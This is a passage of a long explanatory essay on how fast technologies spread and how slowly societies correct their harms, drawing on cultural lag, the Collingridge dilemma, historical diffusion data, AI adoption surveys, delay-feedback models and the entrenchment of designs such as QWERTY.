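# The speed of technological transitions and society's ability to correct them

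## What it means for a society to correct a technology

A technological transition is the period in which a new technology replaces older ways of working across an economy. Spinning machines replaced hand spinning, electric motors replaced factory steam engines, and computers replaced rooms full of clerks. These changes made goods and services cheaper, but some people lost their trades and others lost fingers in the machinery. Societies eventually dealt with these harms. Workers changed jobs, legislators passed laws and injured people sued, but all of that takes time. Artificial intelligence has revived the old worry that a technology can spread so fast that its harms reach almost everyone before anyone has done much about them.

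### Invention, diffusion and transition

Karl Benz patented his invention, a petrol-driven car, in 1886. Cars then spread among the people who might use them, a process called diffusion, but most American families owned no car until the 1920s. The transition was complete only decades later, when Americans had built suburbs, supermarkets and working lives on the assumption that everybody had a car. By then, giving up the car could mean moving house. Economists separately track the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given place, because a country can start late and then adopt the technology quickly.

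The share of possible users who have adopted a technology usually follows a stretched S-shaped curve over time. Few people adopt it at first, because it is expensive, unreliable and strange. Adoption then rises steeply as prices fall, repairers and suppliers multiply, and people copy their neighbours. It levels off when the only people left have little to gain. Little harm is visible in the early stage, but the number of people exposed can multiply within a few years once adoption starts to rise steeply.

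The dates of the big historical transitions are approximate. Mechanisation began in British cotton spinning in the 1760s and 1770s and had replaced handloom weaving by about the middle of the nineteenth century. Electrification began with the first central power stations in the early 1880s and took until around 1930 in American factories and cities, and longer on farms. Computerisation began with commercial mainframes in the early 1950s and reached most offices in rich countries with the personal computers of the 1980s and 1990s.

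### Correction and response delay

A correction is a change that reduces or compensates for harm from a technology already in use, redirects the technology towards a different design, or reverses its use. Cars have been corrected in all these ways. A limit on exhaust fumes reduces the harm while people go on driving. An insurer's payment to a cyclist knocked down by a driver compensates for the harm without changing the car. Replacing the petrol engine with an electric motor redirects the technology, and closing a town centre to traffic reverses its use, at least on those streets. A deployment is correctable if people can still change or withdraw it without unbearable expense or disruption once they know about the harm.

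Response delay is the time from the first appearance of a harm to the moment a correction takes effect. Somebody has to notice the harm and trace its cause, people with the power to respond have to decide what to do and do it, and then the measure has to start working. Some of these steps can take much longer than others. With smog, deciding at the national level took far longer than noticing the harm. Smog was stinging eyes in Los Angeles by 1943, and the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced it to car exhaust and refinery fumes around 1950, but Congress did not order deep cuts in exhaust pollution until 1970. Carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most new American models from 1975, while older cars went on polluting until their owners scrapped them.

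Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, divides the same period differently. Embodied AI means robots and other machines that sense and act in the physical world. Liu's observational lag, which corresponds to noticing, lasts until the machines' deployment and their effect on people's tasks become reliably visible. The institutional lag, which covers deciding and some of acting, runs from a verified signal to a "substantive" response. A new enforceable duty or the opening of a formal regulatory review counts as substantive, but speeches and preliminary consultations do not. Counting the opening of a review is generous, since a review can last for years while the harm continues.

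Liu also describes a distributive lag, the time between measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment and the arrival of support for affected workers. This overlaps with the institutional lag, so adding the three lags together would count some months twice. The distributive lag also leaves out corrections other than support for workers, such as a safety rule that begins to have an effect.

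Liu's scheme is most useful for explaining what people miss. In a warehouse, robots may take over the carrying while workers go on picking, packing and checking. Hours and the pace of work may change a good deal, but employment statistics don't reflect this because everyone still has a job. A slow loss of tasks may therefore go unnoticed, whereas a mass layoff would make the news. Liu presents this as a forward-looking argument and concedes that there is little direct data on the deployment of such general-purpose robots.

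### Labour markets, politics and courts

In a feedback loop, people notice a harm and choose a response, which then changes the harm. Much of the correction of past technologies happened through three such loops.

A labour market adjusts to a new machine without anyone having to diagnose the problem. When a machine takes over part of a trade, wages or vacancies fall, some workers leave, and school-leavers choose other work. This reduces the number of people whose jobs the machine threatens, but it does not change the machine or compensate anyone for a lost livelihood. Wages also reflect only some of a technology's harms. They reflect the danger of a crushed hand only if workers know about the danger and can afford to refuse the job, and they barely reflect smog.

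Politics has the widest reach. Legislators can tax, insure, inspect, subsidise and forbid, so every form of correction is open to them. They learn of harms from voters, unions, newspapers and official statistics, so they may overlook harms to people who are unorganised and missing from the statistics.

Courts act only when somebody sues. A judge needs a claimant with a loss, a defendant who may be responsible and a legal category that fits, and the usual remedy is money for that claimant. A judgment can still affect other people, because it warns everyone in the defendant's position and people settle other disputes based on what a judge would probably do. The introduction to the essay collection *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) contrasts legislation and regulation, which guide conduct in advance, with adjudication,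 which deals with problems afterwards. For most technologies, however, legislation has also come afterwards. The loops also affect each other, because workers who cannot find new jobs vote and claimants who keep losing in court go to their legislators.

### Cultural lag

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn named this delay "cultural lag". He distinguished material culture, such as houses, factories and machines, from "adaptive culture", the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to material things. Inventions usually change material culture first, and adaptive culture follows, sometimes many years later. Ogburn expected modern societies to have many such lags. As the profile *William Fielding Ogburn* explains, he thought of inventions as new combinations of existing elements, so a larger stock of inventions would produce still more, and each would require adjustments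 elsewhere.

Ogburn also tried to measure one such lag, in the adoption of workmen's compensation laws. These laws pay injured workers without a lawsuit over whose fault the accident was, and 42 of the 48 American states put one into force between 1910 and 1921. To estimate when the laws were first needed, Ogburn had to work backward, because nobody had counted industrial accidents in the earlier decades. He took the death rate of about 1913, roughly one a year for every thousand men in industry, transport and trade, and applied it to the 3.5 million men in such work in 1870. That gives 3,500 deaths in 1870, and the same method gives about 300,000 over the forty years to 1910. Even at half the rate, he thought, the need was plain sometime between 1850 and 1870. Most industrial states had acted by about 1915, which makes a lag of 45 to 65 years.

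American states were slow to compensate injured workers even though a remedy was known, since Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884. Ogburn pointed out that most state legislatures met only every two years, and that injured workers were only one class, while the law needed the consent of the whole society, including the people who would have to pay. The case is evidence against the view that slow change guarantees a timely response, because American industry grew over decades and the response still took about half a century.

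The method's main weakness is the choice of starting date. Calling a law late requires a judgement about when it should have come, and Ogburn admitted that this was often a matter of opinion and that not every proposed reform proves a lag. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the concept's long career, reports that later critics went further and called the concept of lag subjective. It attributes the concept's survival partly to the way it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. Counting from the first appearance of a harm removes some of the judgement, though people can still disagree about which injuries to blame on the technology.

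### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is hard to correct a technology early. While a technology is young, people could change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The reason is entrenchment, the growing difficulty of changing a technology as investments, habits and interests build up around it.

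Collingridge still saw some hope of controlling technology. He wanted decisions to be "corrigible", so that people could discover a mistake quickly and fix it cheaply, and he distrusted projects with long lead times, huge units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. He also distrusted experts, partly because of a case that Genus and Stirling recount. In the 1930s a single scientist dominated research on lead in the environment, and his findings determined a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. When the leading authority has declared something safe, society can take a very long time to notice the harm.

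Since 1980, societies have controlled new technologies better than the bleakest reading of Collingridge's dilemma would suggest. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, a new technology often does its damage in familiar ways. A new engine still burns fuel, for example, and chemists know what the fumes do. Pollution regulators have therefore tended to lag and then catch up. The article even counts civilian nuclear power, Collingridge's leading example, as a success in risk management, partly because a small number of sites run by technically competent organisations is easier to supervise. It also notes that catching up late works only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime, and that control has been harder where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology is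 a diffuse bundle of capabilities. AI looks much more like these harder cases than like a new car engine.

Collingridge's statement of the dilemma does not include speed. Knowledge and entrenchment both grow as people use a technology, so if it spreads twice as fast, both may arrive in half the time with nothing else changed. Speed makes matters worse only if part of the response takes a fixed amount of time however fast the technology spreads, as with a legislature that sits every two years or a disease that takes twenty years to appear.

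The "pacing problem" is the claim that such calendars are falling further behind. Marchant and colleagues argue that science and technology have sped up while legal and ethical oversight has slowed. As evidence of the speedup, Marchant's own chapter relies on trends like Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But Moore's law measures what engineers can make, not how fast people adopt it or are harmed by it. Marchant also offers evidence that legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed, which bears more directly on response delay.

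One of his examples does not depend on change accelerating. Congress wrote clean-air requirements as though knowledge would not change, tying them to a particular ozone standard. It made no allowance for a new standard, even though the same statute ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to keep the standard up to date.

### Two hypotheses about speed

One hypothesis is that society's corrections fall behind when a technology spreads fast. Polanyi (1944), in *The Great Transformation*, argued something close to this about the enclosures of Tudor England, when landlords fenced off open fields and turned ploughland into sheep pasture. The Crown legislated against enclosure for a century and a half without stopping it, and later historians called the laws futile. Polanyi replied that the laws had succeeded by slowing enclosure, because whether dispossessed villagers could find another living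 depended on how fast they lost the old one compared with how fast they could adjust. The argument is good, but the evidence for it is thin. By his own account, landlords got their servants onto the juries, and some escaped a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across the pasture. He gives no estimate of how many years the laws delayed enclosure.

The rival hypothesis is that fast spread exposes harm sooner and provokes a stronger response. *Social Control of Technological Risks* contains the core of the reasoning: as the number of cars or factories grows, their defenders find it harder to argue that the problem is too small to bother with, and campaigners who lost the first round or two start to win. Polanyi's account of the nineteenth century as a "double movement", in which markets kept expanding and a countermovement kept checking them, also supports this hypothesis. So does Liu's warehouse,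 since a change gradual enough not to show up in the statistics may never be corrected.

If speed outruns correction, faster transitions should harm more people before society responds, and the response should be weaker or more expensive because more has been built around the technology. If speed provokes correction, society should respond to faster transitions sooner and with tougher measures. A mixture is quite possible, since rapid spread might cut the time it takes to notice a harm from decades to months without shortening the time it takes to pass a law.

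## How fast technologies spread, from electric motors to AI

Anyone testing these hypotheses has to decide what counts as fast. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, gained users faster than the personal computer or the internet. Far fewer companies have reorganised their work around it, so AI could look fairly slow by that measure.

### Three measures of speed

The adoption lag ends when a technology gets its first users in a country. A single telephone exchange in the capital is enough to end it, so a country can have a short lag but still have very few telephones.

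To measure the spread after that, economists often take the time from 10% to 90% of eventual users. Since Zvi Griliches studied hybrid corn in the American Midwest in 1957, they have usually described the S-shaped curve with a logistic equation:

share of users = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is time in years, K is the ceiling where adoption levels off, b sets how steep the climb is and a sets when it happens. Adoption reaches 10% of the ceiling when a + bt equals −ln 9, and 90% when it equals ln 9, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes 2 ln 9 / b years, or about 4.4/b. If b is 0.2, that is 22 years, and doubling b halves the time. Nobody knows K until the curve has flattened. If only half of all households will ever want a device, it has almost finished spreading when 45% own one, but anyone who expects every household to buy one will think it is less than halfway there.

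Intensity of use is how much people use a technology once they have it, measured in units such as kilowatt-hours, tonnes of steel or hours at a screen. In a count of users, a programmer who works with a chatbot all day counts the same as a cook who asks it for one recipe a month. Use can also keep growing after everyone has adopted a technology, as when households wired for lighting go on to buy refrigerators. This may be why Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the logistic curve stops fitting when the measure includes intensity.

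### Two centuries of adoption lags

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average of 45 years. Historical records rarely show when a technology was first used in a country, so they inferred the date from the shape of its later growth. In their model, use rises very quickly just after a technology arrives and then settles into a steady trend, so a curve that is still bending sharply points to a recent arrival.

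Merchant shipping shows how this works. In the 2008 version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn found that the American steam and motor fleet was already on a fairly flat path early in the records, which implies adoption around 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. The curves for other countries are steeper, which implies later adoption, in 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Nearly a third of the method's estimates had a country adopting a technology more than ten years before it was invented, usually because the data were noisy or started too late, and Comin and Hobijn discarded those estimates.

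In the retained estimates, the average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival was 4.3 years shorter for every ten years later that the technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so lags began shrinking long before computers. This makes it harder to date the pacing problem to the digital age.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and also estimated intensity. They inferred it from the height of each country's curve after the early bend, allowing for richer countries buying more of everything. Some of their results are below, with intensity converted from logarithms to percentages.

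| Technology | Invention date | Average adoption lag | Average intensity, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Adoption lags fell faster outside the West than in it, so poorer countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich ones. But non-Western countries use a technology only about 47% as intensively as Western ones on average, and the gap tends to be wider for newer technologies. This trend is much weaker than the fall in lags. The invention date accounts for 41% of the variation in non-Western lags but only 11% of the variation in intensity, and the gap is bigger for cars than for the internet, even though the internet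 is newer.

Another reason for caution about the shrinking lags is that the sample contains technologies that had already spread widely enough to leave good records, so a recent invention could qualify only if it had spread quickly. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, added newer technologies in a 2026 update and found an average lag of two years for 4G mobile networks, but 56 for solar power and 37 for electric cars. They date electric cars to 1973, the same year as the personal computer, based on a General Motors prototype, although Americans were driving electric cars around 1900. An earlier starting date would make their lag far longer.

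Fink and colleagues also report that developing countries use 4G more intensively than advanced countries, at 135% of the advanced-country level, and see this as evidence of leapfrogging. However, their data count everyone living within range of a 4G network, including many people who cannot afford a phone, so the result measures coverage rather than use.

### How factories electrified

Thomas Edison had a working light bulb in 1879 and a large power station in Manhattan in 1882. By 1900, electric lighting had reached only 3% of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories. The economist Paul David gave these figures in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer", which the newsletter *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* revisits. David wanted to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s, and he thought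 electricity offered a precedent.

A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which turned long iron shafts running through the building. Belts connected the shafts to the machines. Managers had to place the machines along the shafts, and every machine stopped when the engine did. The first owners to electrify often replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually they put a motor on each machine.

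The last step brought most of the benefit, because managers could now arrange machines in the order of the work, shut one down without stopping the rest, and put up lighter single-storey buildings. They often needed a new factory to get all this, but the old one usually still made money. According to David, the delay occurred because owners sensibly waited until their old buildings and equipment wore out, while engineers and managers learned how to design the new kind of plant.

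The productivity figures fit this timing. Devine (1983) found that output per man-hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. He attributes the faster growth to natural gas and oil as well as electricity, so electric motors cannot explain all of it.

### Were computers faster?

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compared the spread of electricity and information technology. They dated the start of each transition to the year the technology reached 1% in the median industry, which was 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. Electrification levelled off around 1929, after 35 years. Computers were still spreading in 2003, after 32 years, with no sign of slowing. Adoption of electricity had stopped accelerating by about 1905, while adoption of computers kept accelerating until about 1997.

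They concluded that computers spread more slowly than electricity among firms, although the price of computing had fallen about ten-thousandfold since 1960 and the price of electricity only about tenfold over the twentieth century. One explanation they suggest is that when prices fall steeply, buyers benefit from waiting for a much cheaper machine next year. Among households, computers and electricity spread at about the same pace. Nearly 70% of American homes had electricity 35 years after its starting date, and home computers were on a similar path.

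One weakness in the comparison for firms is that Jovanovic and Rousseau measured electricity as a share of factory horsepower but computers as a share of all business capital. Electric motors could supply nearly all of a factory's horsepower, but computers could never make up nearly all of a company's capital, which also includes buildings and lorries. The smaller share for computers therefore means little. The finding that computers took longer to level off is better evidence, because it depends on the shape of the curve rather than its height.

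### AT&T's ninety years

Delays like these can happen even when a company has the knowledge and money to adopt a technology. American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), which ran most of the American telephone system, was the country's largest firm for most of the twentieth century, could raise capital, and made its own equipment. An inventor had devised a machine for connecting calls without an operator in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and did not replace its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island off California, until 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) try to explain why it took so long.

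AT&T had a strong reason to automate. An exchange with 10,000 subscribers has about 50 million possible pairs of callers, and one with 100,000 has about 5 billion. As cities grew, switchboards became bottlenecks, service got worse and the company needed so many operators that by the 1920s they made up more than half of its workforce. Its managers had understood the problem since the 1900s, when they were testing automatic equipment.

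But AT&T had built its whole business around the operator. Its prices, billing, accounts, equipment and dealings with customers all depended on a person connecting the call, so a machine that could connect calls was of little use until the rest had changed. Feigenbaum and Gross call such work an "integral task". Census records support their account. Feigenbaum and Gross report in a 2023 draft that when a city switched to dial, the local telephone workforce lost operators but gained electrical engineers, mechanics, managers and service inspectors.

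This explains the late start better than it explains the sixty years that followed. Feigenbaum and Gross point to market size to explain those years. Automatic switching paid off in big cities, where there were too many possible connections to manage by hand, but much less in small towns, where a few operators could cope. AT&T therefore extended it gradually, as the equipment improved and towns grew. In 1940 a congressional hearing was warned that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years", but this took another 38 years. The end date is a little misleading because the last place to switch was a small island, and people in large cities had been dialling for decades.

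AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, so it may have been slow to automate simply because it had little pressure to. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation encouraged spending on machinery, because AT&T could use the investment to justify higher charges. That answers only part of the objection, because a monopolist can still postpone a difficult reorganisation without losing customers to a rival that has already done it. Some small independent companies were installing automatic exchanges in the 1890s, though they had far less of an existing system to rebuild.

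Some technologies spread quickly without this kind of upheaval. Farmers could plant hybrid corn much as they had planted the old kind, and doctors could prescribe antibiotics without reorganising their practices. Feigenbaum and Gross borrow a similar distinction for AI from the economist Ajay Agrawal and his colleagues, who separate "point solutions", such as a fraud detector that can be added to an existing payment system, from "system solutions" that work only if a company redesigns much of what it does.

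### AI by the same measures

The chatbot ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and people in most countries could use it within months. The adoption lag is close to zero if measured from that release, but more than sixty years if measured from the first neural networks in the 1950s. The time from 10% to 90% of final adoption is still unknown, because nobody knows how high adoption will go.

The number of people using generative AI has risen very quickly. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin, David Deming and colleagues found in a survey that about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. They estimate that only about 20% used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its model in 1981, and about 30% used the internet three years after it opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995. The comparison somewhat favors AI,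 because a computer cost weeks of wages in 1984, while most people trying ChatGPT already had a phone and an internet connection and could use it for free.

In the same survey, about 37% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but its use took up less than 6% of the hours worked by all workers. That averages roughly six hours in a forty-hour week for those who used it.

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on what the survey asks. The US Census Bureau found that fewer than 4% of businesses were using AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and about 10% two years later. At the end of 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, and the figure jumped to around 17%. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 88% of organisations said they regularly used AI somewhere, but only about a third had begun to spread it across the organisation. McKinsey's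 respondents come disproportionately from large companies, whereas the Census Bureau's firms are mostly small. AI use has grown since these surveys.

Part of the gap between people and firms comes from how surveys count them. A company with five employees and a company with fifty thousand each count as one firm, and a manager may not know that half the staff are pasting their reports into a chatbot. But adoption also takes more work for a firm. One person can start using a chatbot in a minute and give it up the next day. A company that wants to hand over a whole process has to connect the AI to its records, decide who checks the results and who answers for mistakes, and retrain or move the people who used to do the work. Most American workers who use AI have added it to their existing way of working, much as early factory owners bought an electric motor but left the shafts in place.

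Ford tried to go further, as Ryan McManus, an adviser to company boards, describes in a September 2026 commentary, Lichtenberg (2026), *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI*. Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras, along with automated quality systems meant to replace veteran engineers. The systems disappointed, and Ford rehired veterans to train the systems and teach younger staff. It later returned to the top of an industry quality ranking. McManus earns a living helping companies adopt AI, so he has an interest in arguing that they are too slow. He also notes that only 22% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclose that their boards oversee AI. But a company can use AI heavily without board oversight, so this figure doesn't show how widely companies use it.

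### Decades, or a century in a few years

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the slow pattern to hold. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes between improving AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. Better methods can appear every few months, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that organisations, laws and habits limit the speed of adoption, and that the economic transformation will take decades. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's own tests, but missed two-thirds of cases when independent researchers checked it in a hospital.

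In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years. They estimate that human research effort was growing by less than 5% a year, while AI's capacity for intellectual work was growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI can do the work of researchers, total research effort would rise sharply even if progress in AI then slowed. If a century of progress were compressed into a decade, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would last a little over one day, but the people in charge would not think ten times faster.

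MacAskill and Moorhouse's case is more about invention, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is more about adoption. Laboratories could develop a century's worth of drugs and materials while hospitals and builders were still testing the first few. Low adoption among firms therefore does not refute MacAskill and Moorhouse, nor does a much more capable new AI model refute Narayanan and Kapoor.

They disagree mainly about whether AI will remove the obstacles that slowed down electricity and the dial telephone. People had to redesign factories around electric motors. An AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, can read a company's manuals, use its existing software and write code to connect its systems. It might therefore take over a job with much less reorganisation, or help to plan the reorganisation. New firms can also avoid reorganisation because they have no old system to dismantle.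 Jovanovic and Rousseau found surges of new companies on the stock market during both electrification and computerisation.

Expert forecasts don't settle how long deployment will take. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They attribute the 69-year gap to the time needed for economic deployment, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both answers. The gap mostly shows that people give very different dates when asked about tasks and about occupations. The forecasts do bear on capability, since surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates.

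By late 2026, the evidence favored Narayanan and Kapoor's view of established companies. Ford's trouble came from the kind of dependency that had delayed AT&T, and McManus was still urging boards to hurry. Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale of decades is less secure, because it is based on technologies that could not help with their own adoption, and AI has already spread among individuals faster than those precedents would suggest. MacAskill and Moorhouse seem to have a stronger case on the pace of invention. According to McManus, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued in September 2026 for slowing AI down, and the heads of rival companies quickly endorsed the idea, which would be odd if they thought progress was about to stall. MacAskill and Moorhouse's full century of progress in a few years is still a forecast, and nobody has yet seen physical industry move anywhere near that fast.

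How much time society has to correct a harm from AI depends on how that harm spreads. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the number of people exposed grows with the number of users, which went from almost nobody to most American adults in under three years. If companies replace staff with AI, the losses grow only as fast as the companies reorganise, which was slow enough for Ford to change its plans.

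## Why a late correction can fail

Suppose people recognise a harm when a technology has reached 5% of its eventual users, and a correction takes effect ten years later. Ten years is fairly quick by historical standards, since Congress took about twice as long to act on smog once its cause was known. But it can be far too long if the technology spreads quickly.

### The same ten years on two curves

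The logistic equation for the S-shaped curve is easier to use in this form:

adopters / eventual users still to adopt = e^(a + bt)

The letters mean the same as before. The ratio on the left grows by the same percentage every year. It is 1 to 9 at 10% adoption and 9 to 1 at 90%, so it grows 81-fold between those two points, however long that takes.

If adoption follows a logistic curve, the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by a constant factor each year, and it grows 81-fold between 10% and 90% adoption. At 5% adoption the ratio is 1 to 19. If the climb from 10% to 90% takes 40 years, the ratio triples in the next ten years and adoption reaches about 14%. If the climb takes 8 years, the ratio grows 243-fold in those ten years and adoption reaches about 93%. For the faster technology, a legislature would have to act within two years, before adoption passes 14%.

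This assumes that people notice the harm at 5% adoption in both cases, which is probably too favorable to the fast technology. Doctors often need to see a certain number of patients before they notice a pattern. Suppose instead that people notice a harm after a certain total amount of use, and that the slow technology reaches this total at 5% adoption. The fast technology reaches it sooner, but by then 23% of its eventual users have adopted it. The results for ten million eventual users are below.

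| | 40-year climb | 8-year climb, noticed at 5% | 8-year climb, noticed after the same total use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years from 1% adoption to noticing | 15 | 3 | 6 |
| Adoption when people notice | 5% | 5% | 23% |
| Adoption ten years later | 14% | 93% | 99% |
| Total use before the correction, in user-years | 13 million | 48 million | 78 million |

In the last column, faster spread exposes the harm sooner, as the rival hypothesis predicts, and the time from 1% adoption to the correction falls from 25 years to 16. But the whole reduction comes from noticing the harm earlier. Deciding and acting still take ten years, which is now long enough for almost everyone to adopt the technology.

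Public alarm might shorten those ten years too, since politicians find it hard to ignore a harm that reaches a quarter of the population. But the response would have to take effect in less than two and a half years to keep total use before the correction down to the slow technology's 13 million user-years.

### Acting on old news

So far the correction has been a single event. In practice, authorities often keep adjusting a policy, using figures that describe the situation some years ago. The simplest equation for this kind of delayed feedback is

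x'(t) = −k x(t − d)

Here x is how far a harm exceeds the target level, and x' is how fast x is changing. The response delay is d, and the response strength k is the fraction of the old excess that the authorities remove each year.

Suppose the delay is ten years and the harm starts 100 units above the target. If k is 0.03, the harm falls by 3 units a year for the first ten years, then more slowly, and settles at the target. If k is 0.1, the harm reaches the target in year ten, but the authorities are using ten-year-old figures, so they keep tightening the rules until year twenty and overshoot by 50 units. If k is 0.2, the harm reaches the target in year five and is 150 units below it by year fifteen, further from the target than at the start. Overshooting can also hurt people, such as patients who go without a useful drug because the rules have become too strict.

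What matters is k multiplied by d. The thresholds are in Haskovec (2020), *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, which measures time in units that make k equal to 1:

- If kd is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, the system settles smoothly.
- If kd is between 1/e and π/2, or about 1.57, it overshoots in both directions, but the swings shrink and it settles.
- If kd is above π/2, the swings get wider and wider.

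Both thresholds come from trying a solution of the form e^(λt), which works if λ = −k e^(−λd). For a smooth decline, λ must be a negative real number. Substituting y = −λd gives kd = y e^(−y), which has a maximum of 1/e, so a smooth decline is possible only when kd is no larger than 1/e. For a swing of constant size, λ must be an imaginary number, iω, which first becomes possible when ω = k and kd = π/2. Each full swing then takes four times the delay, or forty years in the example.

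The equation suggests that making a late law stronger can't make up for the delay. With a ten-year delay, authorities overshoot if each year they try to remove more than about 4% of the excess that existed ten years earlier. If they try to remove more than about 16%, they cause growing swings. With a one-year delay, they could remove 37% a year without overshooting. If lawmakers can't shorten the delay, they may do better with a mild measure that they tighten in steps.

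In this equation the harm stays where it is if nobody acts, which is unlike a technology that is still spreading. Biologists have a related equation for animal populations that includes growth:

x'(t) = r x(t) [1 − x(t − d)/K]

Now x is the size of the population, r is the growth rate when the population is small, and K is the number of animals the habitat can support. Growth slows in response to crowding d years earlier. According to *Analysis and Applications of Delay Differential Equations in Biology and Medicine* (2017), the population always settles at K if rd is at most 3/2. Doubling the growth rate therefore has the same effect on stability as doubling the delay.

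If K is the amount of a technology that a society can safely live with, and the growth rates come from the two curves above, a ten-year delay gives an rd of about 1.1 for the slow technology and 5.5 for the fast one. The slow technology may overshoot K a little but settles, while the fast one repeatedly booms and crashes.

Booms and crashes in animal populations are only a loose analogy for lawmaking. Animals respond to crowding automatically, but lawmakers may know that last year's ban has not taken full effect yet and hold off from adding another. Laws also tend to stay on the books, so an excessive law is more likely to remain than to be followed by an equally excessive repeal.

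Another difference is that societies respond through many channels with different delays. An insurer may raise premiums within a year, while a court case takes five years and a statute ten. This variety should help keep the response stable. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) proves that, for linear equations of this kind, a loop that is stable with one fixed delay is also stable if the delays are spread around the same average.

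The equation's most misleading assumption is probably that a correction is as easy in year thirty as in year one. Real technologies become entrenched, so by the time their effects are clear they are hard to change, which is the late half of the Collingridge dilemma.

### How entrenchment builds up

The simplest cause of entrenchment is sunk capital. An owner who has already paid for a machine will keep it as long as running it costs less than buying and running a new one. Puffert points out in *Path Dependence* that this effect lasts only as long as the equipment. Sunk capital therefore doesn't explain why an old design survives after the original machines wear out.

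Complementary investments can last much longer. Railway track and wheels have to fit each other, but they wear out at different times. When the wheels wear out, the railway buys new ones to fit the old track, and later it lays new track to fit those wheels. The most common gauge (the distance between the rails), 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from a horse-drawn coal tramway near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson had worked. It has outlasted all of the original equipment, even though most engineers have favored a wider gauge.

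Organised interests kept Britain's small coal wagons on the rails until the middle of the twentieth century. Collieries and other private owners held many of the wagons, and nineteenth-century regulations required railways to carry even antiquated ones at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and removing them would have meant compensating their owners. Change came only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines.

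Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons because they allowed small deliveries and saved on road haulage. Scott found that few customers benefited from this. Scott's account seems stronger, especially since the wagons disappeared soon after the ownership rules changed.

People can also lose the skills they would need to go back to an older technology. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s, then resumed about a decade later because it was worried about attacks on satellite navigation. That was fairly easy, because merchant officers still learned the skill and there were people who could teach it. If the navy had waited fifty years and no teachers were left, it would have had to relearn the skill from books.

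### The keyboard dispute

The most famous argument about entrenchment is David (1985), *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, which argued that typists got stuck with an inferior keyboard layout through an accident of timing. Christopher Latham Sholes had arranged the keys partly to stop the metal typebars of an early typewriter from jamming. By 1880 there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rivals were bringing out designs that didn't jam in this way. Some had a more sensible layout, with ten letters in the main row that could spell more than 70% of English words.

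Then touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and teachers taught it on QWERTY. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could already use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Rival manufacturers could switch to QWERTY cheaply, but typists could not easily learn a different layout. In David's account, QWERTY was locked in by the mid-1890s.

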